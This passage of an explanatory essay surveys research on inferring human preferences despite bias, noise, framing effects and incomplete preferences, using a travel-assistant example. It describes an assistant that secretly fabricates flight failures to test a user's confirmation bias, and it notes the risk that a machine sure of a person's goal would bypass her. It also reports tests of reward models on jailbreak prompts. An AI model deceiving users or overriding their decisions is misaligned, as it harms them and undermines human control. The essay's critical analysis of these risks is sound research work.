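Still, people regularly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which wishes are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they couldn't have learned these *normative assumptions* from observation alone. Their result therefore limits what a machine can learn without such assumptions, but leaves open how few it needs.

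### A biased person who looks unbiased

The anti-rational traveller is an extreme case, but Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that an ordinary distortion can also be undetectable. They simulate a user facing a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which she repeatedly picks one of several options, each with a success rate she doesn't know. She starts with a rough belief about each option. Before every choice, she draws one plausible success rate per option from her beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a method known as Thompson sampling. She then updates her beliefs based on what she thinks happened. The machine sees her choices but not the outcomes.

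Her distortion has two numbers. She records a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. If an option's true success rate is μ, the rate at which she records successes is

recorded rate = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

Take two airlines, one of which gives her a good flight 90% of the time and the other 50%, and let u = 0.8 and v = 0.1. She forgets a fifth of the good flights and looks back kindly on a tenth of the bad ones. Her recorded rates are

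- first airline: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73
- second airline: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45

She behaves exactly like an unbiased traveller whose airlines give good flights 73% and 45% of the time. Both travellers start with the same beliefs, so their first choices have the same probabilities. After choosing the first airline, each records a good flight with probability 0.73, so their updated beliefs also have the same probabilities, and the same argument applies to every later choice. However long the machine watches, it can do no better than guess which traveller it is watching. In simulations, two standard classifiers and the theoretically best decision rule all scored 50%.

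Whether this matters depends on the distortion. If u is larger than v, the better option still has the higher recorded rate. The traveller above will mostly fly with the first airline, and an assistant that books it for her serves her well without detecting the bias. The assistant will underestimate how much better that airline is, because the gap has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.28, and that could matter when it weighs quality against price. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the recorded rates become 0.35 and 0.55, so she settles on the worse airline and the assistant concludes that it is better. Biechy and colleagues included a distortion with these values in their simulations, and it was as undetectable as the others.

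The equivalence no longer holds if the machine knows the true success rates. An assistant that can look up punctuality records can compare them with what the traveller seems to believe. But if a "good flight" means one she enjoyed, no record exists, and her enjoyment is what the assistant is trying to learn.

### Making an option fail on purpose

Confirmation bias differs from a fixed distortion because its strength depends on what the person already believes. In the model used by Biechy and colleagues, a user always notices an option's successes, but the surer she is that the option is good, the less likely she is to register its failures. She can therefore become locked in to a worse option, and she would then pass any test of stability. In one simulation, users began with a favourable view of an option that succeeded 50% of the time, although another succeeded 80% of the time. They became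 locked in to the first option in 1,824 of 4,000 runs. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones by choosing inferior options.

The same dependence on belief can reveal a user's bias. Suppose that a user is about 83% confident in an option, and the machine secretly makes it fail 16 times in a row. If she is unbiased, her estimate falls to about 23%, and she will probably switch. If she is strongly biased, she mistakes the failures for successes, her estimate rises to about 95%, and she keeps choosing the option. Biechy and colleagues prove that if she is confident enough at the start, a finite run of forced failures can distinguish the two types as reliably as desired. By their formula, 260 failures are enough for 95% accuracy, but far fewer were enough in simulation.

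| Users classified correctly | Failures if the machine also makes the user's choices | Failures if the user chooses freely |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 16.1 | 9.6 |

The failures in the table are averages for an unbiased user. Users who choose freely have fewer failures because they can leave the failing option, but the test then needs 27 rounds instead of 16 to reach 95% accuracy. The percentages assume that half of all users are biased. If only one in ten were, and the 5% error rate applied to both types, about a third of the users the machine labelled biased would be unbiased.

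The simulated bias was also extreme. At 83% confidence, these users registered about one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias until users registered about 11% of failures at that confidence, the version with free choice no longer reached 95% accuracy within 600 rounds, but the version in which the machine chooses reached it in about 24.

The test can fail completely against a fixed distortion. If v = 0, both types of user record every forced failure as a failure, so they still act identically. The traveller with v = 0.1 would record a tenth of the forced failures as good flights. An unbiased traveller never would, so the two can be told apart in principle, but Biechy and colleagues don't calculate how long this would take. They also leave open whether a machine could detect confirmation bias from observation alone.

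Biechy and colleagues tested simulated users and Qwen3-4B, a small language model, but no people. As an observer, the model performed at chance when it saw no interventions. With a log of forced failures, its yes-or-no verdicts were 68% accurate, although its confidence scores separated the two types much better. When it played the user and had a history of success with an option, it reported a failure as a success up to 35% of the time. That resembles confirmation bias, but it is far weaker than the bias in the simulated users, who misrecorded at least 89% of failures at high confidence.

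### The cost to the person

After sixteen failures in a row, a person may stop using the assistant, and Biechy and colleagues accept that even this shortened test is too disruptive for ordinary use. The test also harms its subjects, since it leaves unbiased users falsely believing that a good option is bad and makes biased users more certain of what they already believed. An assistant that ran this test on a user's choice of airline would have to cancel or sabotage flights, or lie about them, to find out whether she is deceiving herself. That would break the limits on influence and deception meant to keep machines from steering people.

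Biechy and colleagues say that designers should never fabricate outcomes, and that any real test needs consent, low stakes and counter-evidence that the user can check. The travel assistant could show the user her favourite airline's real punctuality record and see whether she changes her mind. This is slower and less conclusive than forcing failures, since she may have reasons for loyalty that the record leaves out, but she ends up better informed whatever the assistant learns. The hint in the puzzle example similarly helps the user while revealing what she wants.

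Identifying a person's bias also brings back the risk from the off-switch game that a machine sure of her goal will bypass her because she makes mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reach a similar result, and note that their model doesn't yet include the value a person may place on deciding for herself.

### What a list of known biases adds

One way around the impossibility results is to give the machine a short list of possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) that does this, using Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences together with specific planning biases. These include short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that.

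In a made-up example, a traveller can take a modest trip worth 5 points or wait one more month for a better one worth 8. She divides each trip's value by one plus the number of months until she takes it. Six months ahead, the modest trip is worth 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 to her and the better one 8 ÷ 8 = 1, so she plans to wait. When the month arrives, the modest trip is worth 5 and the better one 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so she books the modest trip. She does this every year.

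Given only her bookings, a learner that assumes she is noisily rational infers that she prefers the modest trip. A learner that also considers hyperbolic discounting can't rule out that preference from the bookings alone. Her plans rule it out, because only a hyperbolic discounter with rewards 5 and 8 explains both the bookings and the plans. Varied observations can therefore distinguish a preference from a bias when the list of candidate biases is short. If her actual bias isn't on the list, the learner will attribute its effects to her preferences or to the wrong bias.

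### Different noise for different kinds of answer

A less ambitious assumption is that people are noisily rational, but more reliable in some kinds of answer than in others. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues estimate a separate reliability parameter β for each of three kinds: demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts at it, and stopping a robot partway. They give a person a known goal, ask for feedback, and choose the β that best explains the answers. The goal has to be known because the formula multiplies β by the reward, so a careful person with mild preferences answers just like a careless one with strong preferences.

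In simulations with noisily rational users, the estimated β worked about as well as the true one. When users were noisy, it did much better than the common default of β = 1. Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. If the traveller once mistakenly picks a trip that is 5 points worse, the formula with β = 0.5 gives that choice a probability of about 8%, so the true reward function remains plausible. With β = 2, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, and the learner nearly rules out the true reward function.

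They then simulated users with systematic biases. The estimated β improved on the default when users were short-sighted or gave too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with optimistic users, who overrated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a learner that knew the exact bias. The formula couldn't match strongly optimistic behaviour with any reward function. Strongly short-sighted behaviour was easy to match, but nearly every reward function matched it equally well. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in a small grid world.

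The best question to ask also depends on the level of noise. A demonstration contains many choices and reveals more when people are reliable, whereas a simple comparison reveals more when they are erratic. In a user study with seven people, the controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but not from comparisons, which participants answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. The study was small, and the experimenters assigned the goals, so it measured how well people express a given goal, not whether they had one of their own.

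### People who are still finding out what they like

Some choices that look like mistakes are experiments. Suppose a traveller tries a hotel by the station, sleeps badly and never returns. She regrets the first choice, but her decision not to return reflects what she prefers. A learner that assumes her behaviour is fixed treats both choices as the same kind of evidence about her preferences.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found in simulations that modelling a person as a learner can reveal more about her preferences than watching an expert. In its simplest example, a person chooses between two actions, each of which gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. If she knows this, she has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices reveal nothing about her taste. If she doesn't, she tends to repeat an action that gave her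 a fruit she likes and avoid one that gave her a fruit she dislikes. A machine that can see which fruit she got learns her taste from whether she repeats the action.

A machine can learn little about what a learner wants if it assumes that the learner's behaviour is fixed. In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, the machine began with a 4% belief in the right one. After 181 attempts by a simulated learner, a machine that assumed fixed behaviour was barely above that 4%. Treating a person with fixed behaviour as a learner was about as bad. The details of the learning model mattered less. For one typical learner, the machine gave the right reward function a probability of at least 20% across most of the range of learning rules it might have assumed. Watching learners was not always better, since a reliable person with fixed behaviour revealed more in the grid. For a designer with no good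 model of learning, the results support the common practice of letting people practise before recording them.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that how much a machine can infer about a learner's preferences depends on what we assume about her. If we assume only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, the machine can find her favourite option by copying her latest choice, but it can't learn how she ranks the rest. For example, a person who picks the same hotel every time may love it and hate the others, or may like them all equally, and she loses nothing by her choice in either case.

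If she also keeps making noisily rational mistakes while her estimates approach the truth, the machine can recover her whole reward function, up to a constant. Suppose that with β = 1 she ends up choosing three hotels 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The reward gap between the first two is the natural logarithm of 70 ÷ 20, or 1.25 points, and the gap between the second and third is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. The machine can calculate these gaps because she sometimes chooses the worse hotels. The machine also needs the right β, because with β = 0.5 the same percentages would imply gaps twice as large.

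Neither assumption holds for a user in a confirmation trap. Her losses never shrink, and her estimates move away from the truth as she gains experience. A machine that copied her latest choice would keep booking the worse option.

These models also assume that she is discovering a preference she already has. A traveller whose taste forms around the first few hotels the assistant happens to offer would show the same pattern of choices, scattered at first and consistent later. If the assistant models her as a learner, it will treat the taste it helped create as one she had all along.

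## Deciding what to do when answers conflict

Suppose the assistant has repeated and reworded its questions and allowed for every bias on its list, but the traveller still picks the cheap trip when it asks about her budget and the direct flight when it asks how she wants to arrive. The assistant has to book something. Some conflicts turn out not to be real. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight answers from people who have no view, and fix questions that people misread. When someone has reasons for both answers, a designer can average her answers, keep only those that hold under every wording, ask her which ones to trust, or leave the conflict open.

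### What averaging does to a conflict

RLHF usually fits a single reward function to all the answers, which is a kind of averaging. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study how this averaging handles *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects an answer but that the learner doesn't see, such as who answered or which of a person's motives was strongest. They prove that a learner that fits the noisily rational formula to unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs ranks the options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

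The table shows three trips and their rewards under the two rules from the first flight example. The traveller bases 60% of their answers on price and the other 40% on the number of changes.

| Trip | Fare and changes | Reward when price decides (60%) | Reward when changes decide (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trip | 100 euros, two changes | 8 | 5 |
| Direct flight | 350 euros, no changes | 3 | 10 |
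| Dear connection | 500 euros, one change | 0 | 7.5 |

If the assistant asks only about the cheap trip and the direct flight, the cheap trip wins 60% of the time and comes first. With the dear connection in the pool, the shares add up as follows:

- cheap trip: 0.6 against the direct flight + 0.6 against the connection = 1.2
- direct flight: 0.4 against the cheap trip + 1.0 against the connection = 1.4
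- dear connection: 0.4 against the cheap trip + 0 against the direct flight = 0.4

The direct flight now ranks first because she would always choose it over the connection, which costs more and has an extra change. With β = 1, the fitted reward function puts the direct flight about 0.3 points ahead of the cheap trip, so it predicts that she picks the cheap trip over the direct flight 42% of the time. She actually does so 60% of the time.

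The cheap trip also has the higher average reward, at 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8 points against 5.8 for the direct flight. So the learner's ranking can be wrong even when the majority prefers the better option in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this, and also that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average reward.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. The information is only a minor inconvenience to them and could matter a great deal to the poorer minority, but a comparison records only which reply someone preferred, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

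The theorem assumes that every pair comes up equally often, which isn't true of a machine that chooses its own questions. In the flight example, if the assistant asks the user to choose between the cheap trip and the direct flight twice as often as it asks about every other pair, the two trips tie. If it asks more often than that, the cheap trip leads. The assistant's choice of questions can therefore decide the booking even if every answer is honest.

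People may not answer honestly, because the Borda count gives them an incentive to misreport. Suppose many annotators rank these trips, 60% of them by price. If just over a third of the price-minded annotators falsely claim to prefer the expensive connection to the direct flight, the direct flight's total drops below the cheap trip's 1.2, so the cheap trip wins.

Averaging works well when the conflict is noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if random influences affect every option in the same way, the learner's ranking generally matches the ranking by average reward. They also warn that the opposite policy, giving extra weight to strong feelings, could hand control to the people with the most extreme views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept averaging when a person's answers vary because she weighs real considerations differently at different times, but not when they vary with wording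 or order. The two-part traveller fits both descriptions, because the wording determines which real consideration she weighs most.

### Keeping only what holds in every frame

Economists face a similar problem when they judge policies for people whose choices depend on how the options are framed. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a relation called *unambiguous choice*, in which option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The traveller never picks the expensive connection when she could have the direct flight, so the direct flight ranks above it. The relation doesn't rank the cheap trip against the direct flight, because each wins under some wording. A designer who uses the relation to remove the connection and then counts the answers gets the cheap trip again, with 60%.

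To apply the rule, a designer has to separate frames from features of the options. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner has to give a woman a red car or a green one, the colour means the same as it would if she chose for herself, so it is a feature of the car. The time at which she chooses is a condition of her own choosing, so it is a frame.

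Bernheim and Rangel prove that unambiguous choice is never circular, so an assistant that accepts only unambiguous improvements can't return to where it started. This rule also makes more distinctions than any other that never overrules a choice. If the choices in each frame follow a consistent ranking, the rule ranks one option above another only when all the frames' rankings agree. It therefore requires agreement among something like Kulveit's sub-agents, without assuming that they exist.

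This caution means the rule often gives no guidance. The person with circular preferences sometimes picks each of the three options from the full menu, so the rule ranks nothing for her. Ordinary noise has the same effect, because a noisily rational person occasionally picks every option, and after enough questions no ranking is left. A designer could relax "always chosen" to "chosen at least 60% of the time", but the rule would no longer guarantee against circular rankings. For example, if the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally common, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time.

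Bernheim and Rangel let a designer discard some choices as evidence, such as those made in confusing or manipulative situations, but want the designer to state the grounds openly and base them on objective criteria where possible. If someone chooses one thing a day ahead and another when the time comes, her choices don't show which to discard. One could argue that choosing ahead gives her self-control, or that she appreciates the reward properly only when it is in front of her.

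An assistant with many users can learn something from people who aren't influenced by the wording, even if it asks each of them only once. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how. Suppose the assistant chooses between the two wordings at random for each user. Under the arrival wording, 70% choose the direct flight, and under the budget wording 40% do. Then:

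- 40% choose the direct flight even when the wording favours the cheap trip, so they would choose it under either wording.
- 30% choose the cheap trip even when the wording favours the direct flight, so they too would choose the same trip under either wording.
- The remaining 30% follow the wording.

The consistent choosers make up 70% of users, and 57% of them (0.4 ÷ 0.7) prefer the direct flight. Averaging the two wordings would give 55%, because the 30% who follow the wording count equally toward both options.

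The method assumes that consistent choosers pick the trip they prefer, and that the wording moves everyone it affects in the same direction. If some people react against the wording, the calculation wrongly counts them as consistent and splits them evenly between the trips. That pulls the result toward 50%, so the true share among consistent choosers would be 57% or more. People who answer at random have the same effect.

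The method doesn't reveal what the 30% who follow the wording want. If none of them prefers the direct flight, 40% of all users do, and if all of them prefer it, 70% do. Without the assumption that the wording pushes everyone the same way, the share could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Goldin and Reck point out that most people could then prefer an option that only a minority chooses under each frame.

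The designer can't assume that the people who follow the wording resemble the rest. Someone with little at stake has less reason to resist a frame than someone who cares a lot. In Goldin and Reck's analysis of workplace pension data, employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want the pension. One remedy is to compare people with similar characteristics, such as how likely they are to leave the firm soon, since employees who were likely to leave disproportionately preferred not to join. Another is to vary something such as time pressure, which changes how many people follow the frame but presumably not what they want. Both remedies need further assumptions before the designer can draw conclusions about the whole group.

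For a single traveller, the 57% is at best a starting belief. If her answers change with the wording, she belongs to the group we learn least about from the method. The method also fails when a bias has the same effect under every frame. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who always overvalue immediate rewards and whose choices don't change with the default. The method counts them as consistent and treats their impatience as a preference.

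### Asking her which answer to trust

A designer can't learn which wording distorts the traveller's answers by studying them more closely, because behaviour alone fits many reward functions, as Armstrong also argues in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. The arrival wording could be manipulating her, freeing her from needless thrift, or changing what she wants.

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests that the machine should learn people's *meta-preferences*, their preferences about how they form preferences and make decisions. For example, a person may want not to be influenced by a prejudice, or may want her decisions to be consistent over time. In his model, an influence counts as a bias only if the person herself regards it as one.

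*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when people tend to be hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose just after lunch. If a worker says "go by what I pick after lunch", that settles the conflict, and the machine does not have to decide which choice reflects her real taste.

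Armstrong lets meta-preferences override ordinary preferences, but meta-preferences can also conflict with sensible behaviour. In a well-known joke, a diner orders apple pie instead of blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Most people would rather not choose like that, and might endorse a rule that options they don't take should never affect their choice. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake breaks this rule, because her choice depends on the larger slice she leaves. She would probably want an exception to the rule, which is a preference about her meta-preferences. Armstrong adds one level for such preferences and stops there, because an endless series of levels might never produce an answer.

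Armstrong warns that the machine's choice of questions can influence which meta-preferences a person endorses. "Would you like to stop wasting money on comfort?" and "Would you like to stop letting small savings spoil your holidays?" both invite a yes, but the two answers support opposite bookings. As a safeguard, he considers having the machine learn only from data it can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But behaviour reveals only some meta-preferences. To find the others, the machine would have to work out what the person would have endorsed if asked, which again depends on the questions. He therefore wants the machine to be conservative and stay close to the meta-preferences that people feel most strongly about. A designer can also repeat and reword questions about meta-preferences, just like any other question.

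Sometimes conflicting answers are both right, each in its own setting. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, Armstrong argues that people don't carry a complete reward function. They have a collection of *partial models*, simplified pictures of familiar situations, and their preferences are clear within each one. He imagines a machine that asks a person what she really wants. She says money, and confirms it when asked if she is sure. A machine that assumes she knows her reward function starts maximising money, while one that assumes she has partial models asks about cases where money comes without the things that usually accompany it, such as whether she would still want it if she couldn't buy anything and everybody despised her.

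The travel assistant could ask whether the traveller still wants the cheapest trip if it lands at three in the morning, or if she has an important meeting the next day. She may turn out to care about price when she travels alone and about rest before a meeting, in which case the two answers never conflicted. Armstrong accepts that the attempt to combine partial preferences may fail. Each hypothetical also draws her attention to something new, so a long series of them could create a preference she didn't have before.

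### Whether there is a true preference to recover

Much of the work on conflicting choices tries to find what a person would choose if her reasoning had no flaws. Infante and colleagues call this approach *preference purification*. They object that it treats a person as an *inner rational agent* with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. CIRL has a similar structure, since it assumes that the person knows exactly what she wants, represented by θ. So do models that explain behaviour with a reward function and a planner that contains all the biases.

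In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others were given the mug and named a price to sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

Advocates of purification would answer that a perfect reasoner would give only one value. Infante and colleagues test this with an imaginary person, SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, but otherwise the same feelings as an ordinary man called Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe takes cake or fruit, depending on which is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake. If these facts don't determine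 which is better for him, he can follow the same inclination as Joe without any error of reasoning. He could also force himself to be consistent by picking an arbitrary ranking, but it wouldn't be one that Joe had all along.

The objection also weakens the case for trusting a person's reflective side over the impulsive one. Infante and colleagues point out that slow, deliberate thinking evolved later than automatic thinking and may mainly support it, so there is no reason to assume that it can produce a complete, consistent set of preferences on its own. A "not for this trip" button still lets the traveller object, but it doesn't give the machine access to her true self.

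They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. Households often fail to choose the cheapest supplier of the same electricity, though hardly anyone wants to pay more for it. An assistant can likewise treat it as a mistake when a traveller pays more for the same seat on the same flight. No such objective ranking exists for mugs, cake or arriving rested.

One defence of this kind of economics is that Bernheim and Rangel's framework doesn't look for an inner agent, because it defines welfare directly in terms of choice instead of well-being or underlying objectives, as Bernheim explains. Infante and colleagues respond that the framework's basic rule settles little. They also argue that discarding suspect choices to strengthen the rule amounts to purification, because the designer then decides when the person was reasoning properly.

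Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise the philosopher Daniel Hausman for endorsing purification, although they acknowledge in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. Hausman regards satisfied preferences as evidence of well-being, not as well-being itself. On that view, removing obvious distortions can improve the evidence even if no hidden ranking exists. He also denies that sound reasoning must always rank every pair of options.

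*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence that distinguishes procedural rationality (how a person reasons) from structural rationality (whether her attitudes fit together). If purified preferences are those that would fit together, nobody needs to find a rational reasoner inside her head. For the traveller, though, either a fixed preference for saving money or one for arriving rested would be coherent, so coherence alone doesn't tell the assistant which trip to book.

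The objection applies only when a person's answers change with the framing and the facts don't show which answer is right. In those cases, the most accurate conclusion may be that the person has no preference. A vegetarian who refuses beef whatever the menu's wording has a preference the assistant can learn, whether or not she has a rational agent inside her.

### Leaving the conflict open

A person has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one to the other nor finds them equally good. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) points out that the usual training data for language models can't record such preferences, because annotators must always pick one of two answers. It proves that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare will appear irrational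 to the machine. She may choose at random, and so sometimes reverse her answer when asked again.

This affects the traveller's control over the machine as well as the quality of its data, since a machine that is sure of her goal has a reason to bypass her if she seems irrational. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the machine must be uncertain of her goal and must also not assume that she can rank everything. A simple start is to let her answer "I can't choose between these."

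That answer is different from "I don't mind." Someone who finds two trips equally good should treat a discount on either as a reason to choose it, whereas someone who can't compare them may still be unable to choose. A 100-euro discount on the direct flight adds 2 points under the price rule. With β = 0.5, a traveller who was indifferent would then pick the direct flight 73% of the time instead of 50%. Telling those two figures apart with reasonable confidence would take about 35 answers, so a designer could test a group of similar users more easily than one person.

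Once the assistant concludes that she has no settled preference, it can show her both trips, with the fare and the arrival time equally prominent, and let her decide. Her decision may still depend on the layout, but she makes it knowing both the fare and the arrival time. If she doesn't reply, the assistant needs a default, because the fare may rise while it waits.

One cautious default is to choose the option with the best worst case. Suppose a compromise trip costs 200 euros and has one change.

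| Trip | Reward by price | Reward by changes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap trip | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct flight | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Compromise | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |

The cautious assistant books the compromise, although the cheap trip has a slightly higher average if price decides 60% of the answers (6.8 against 6.6). Its rule works only if both columns use the same scale. If the wish to avoid changes were twice as strong, the second column would read 10, 20 and 15, and the cheap trip would have the best worst case, at 8. The designer can't infer the relative strength of the two motives from the answers alone, so has to assume it. Unambiguous choice avoids that assumption, but it doesn't rule out any of the three trips.

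Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a cautious rule of this kind on a dataset of chatbot replies. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by how helpful the replies were and half by how harmless they were, but the learner's data didn't show which standard applied to each comparison. Their method learns a distribution of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and the distribution is wide when the hidden context matters. The method detected the mixture of standards. The visible text could explain 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

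They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one for 25% of these prompts. The two versions of the new method did worse, at 31% to 32%, when they scored each reply by the average of its distribution. When they used a value near the bottom of the distribution instead, the figures fell to 20% and 13%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness on ordinary prompts dropped only from 68% to 66%. The test didn't cover chatbots trained with these reward models, but it suggests that knowing where answers conflict helps mainly when the machine also acts more carefully there.

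The assistant can also postpone the decision. Suppose an airline will hold a seat until tomorrow for 20 euros. By the price rule, paying that fee loses 0.4 points, while booking the direct flight for someone who cares only about price loses 5. Holding the seat is worthwhile if she is likely to learn something by then, such as whether her partner minds changing planes. If the two trips are incomparable to her, she may be no closer to a decision tomorrow, and the assistant may have spent the 20 euros for nothing.
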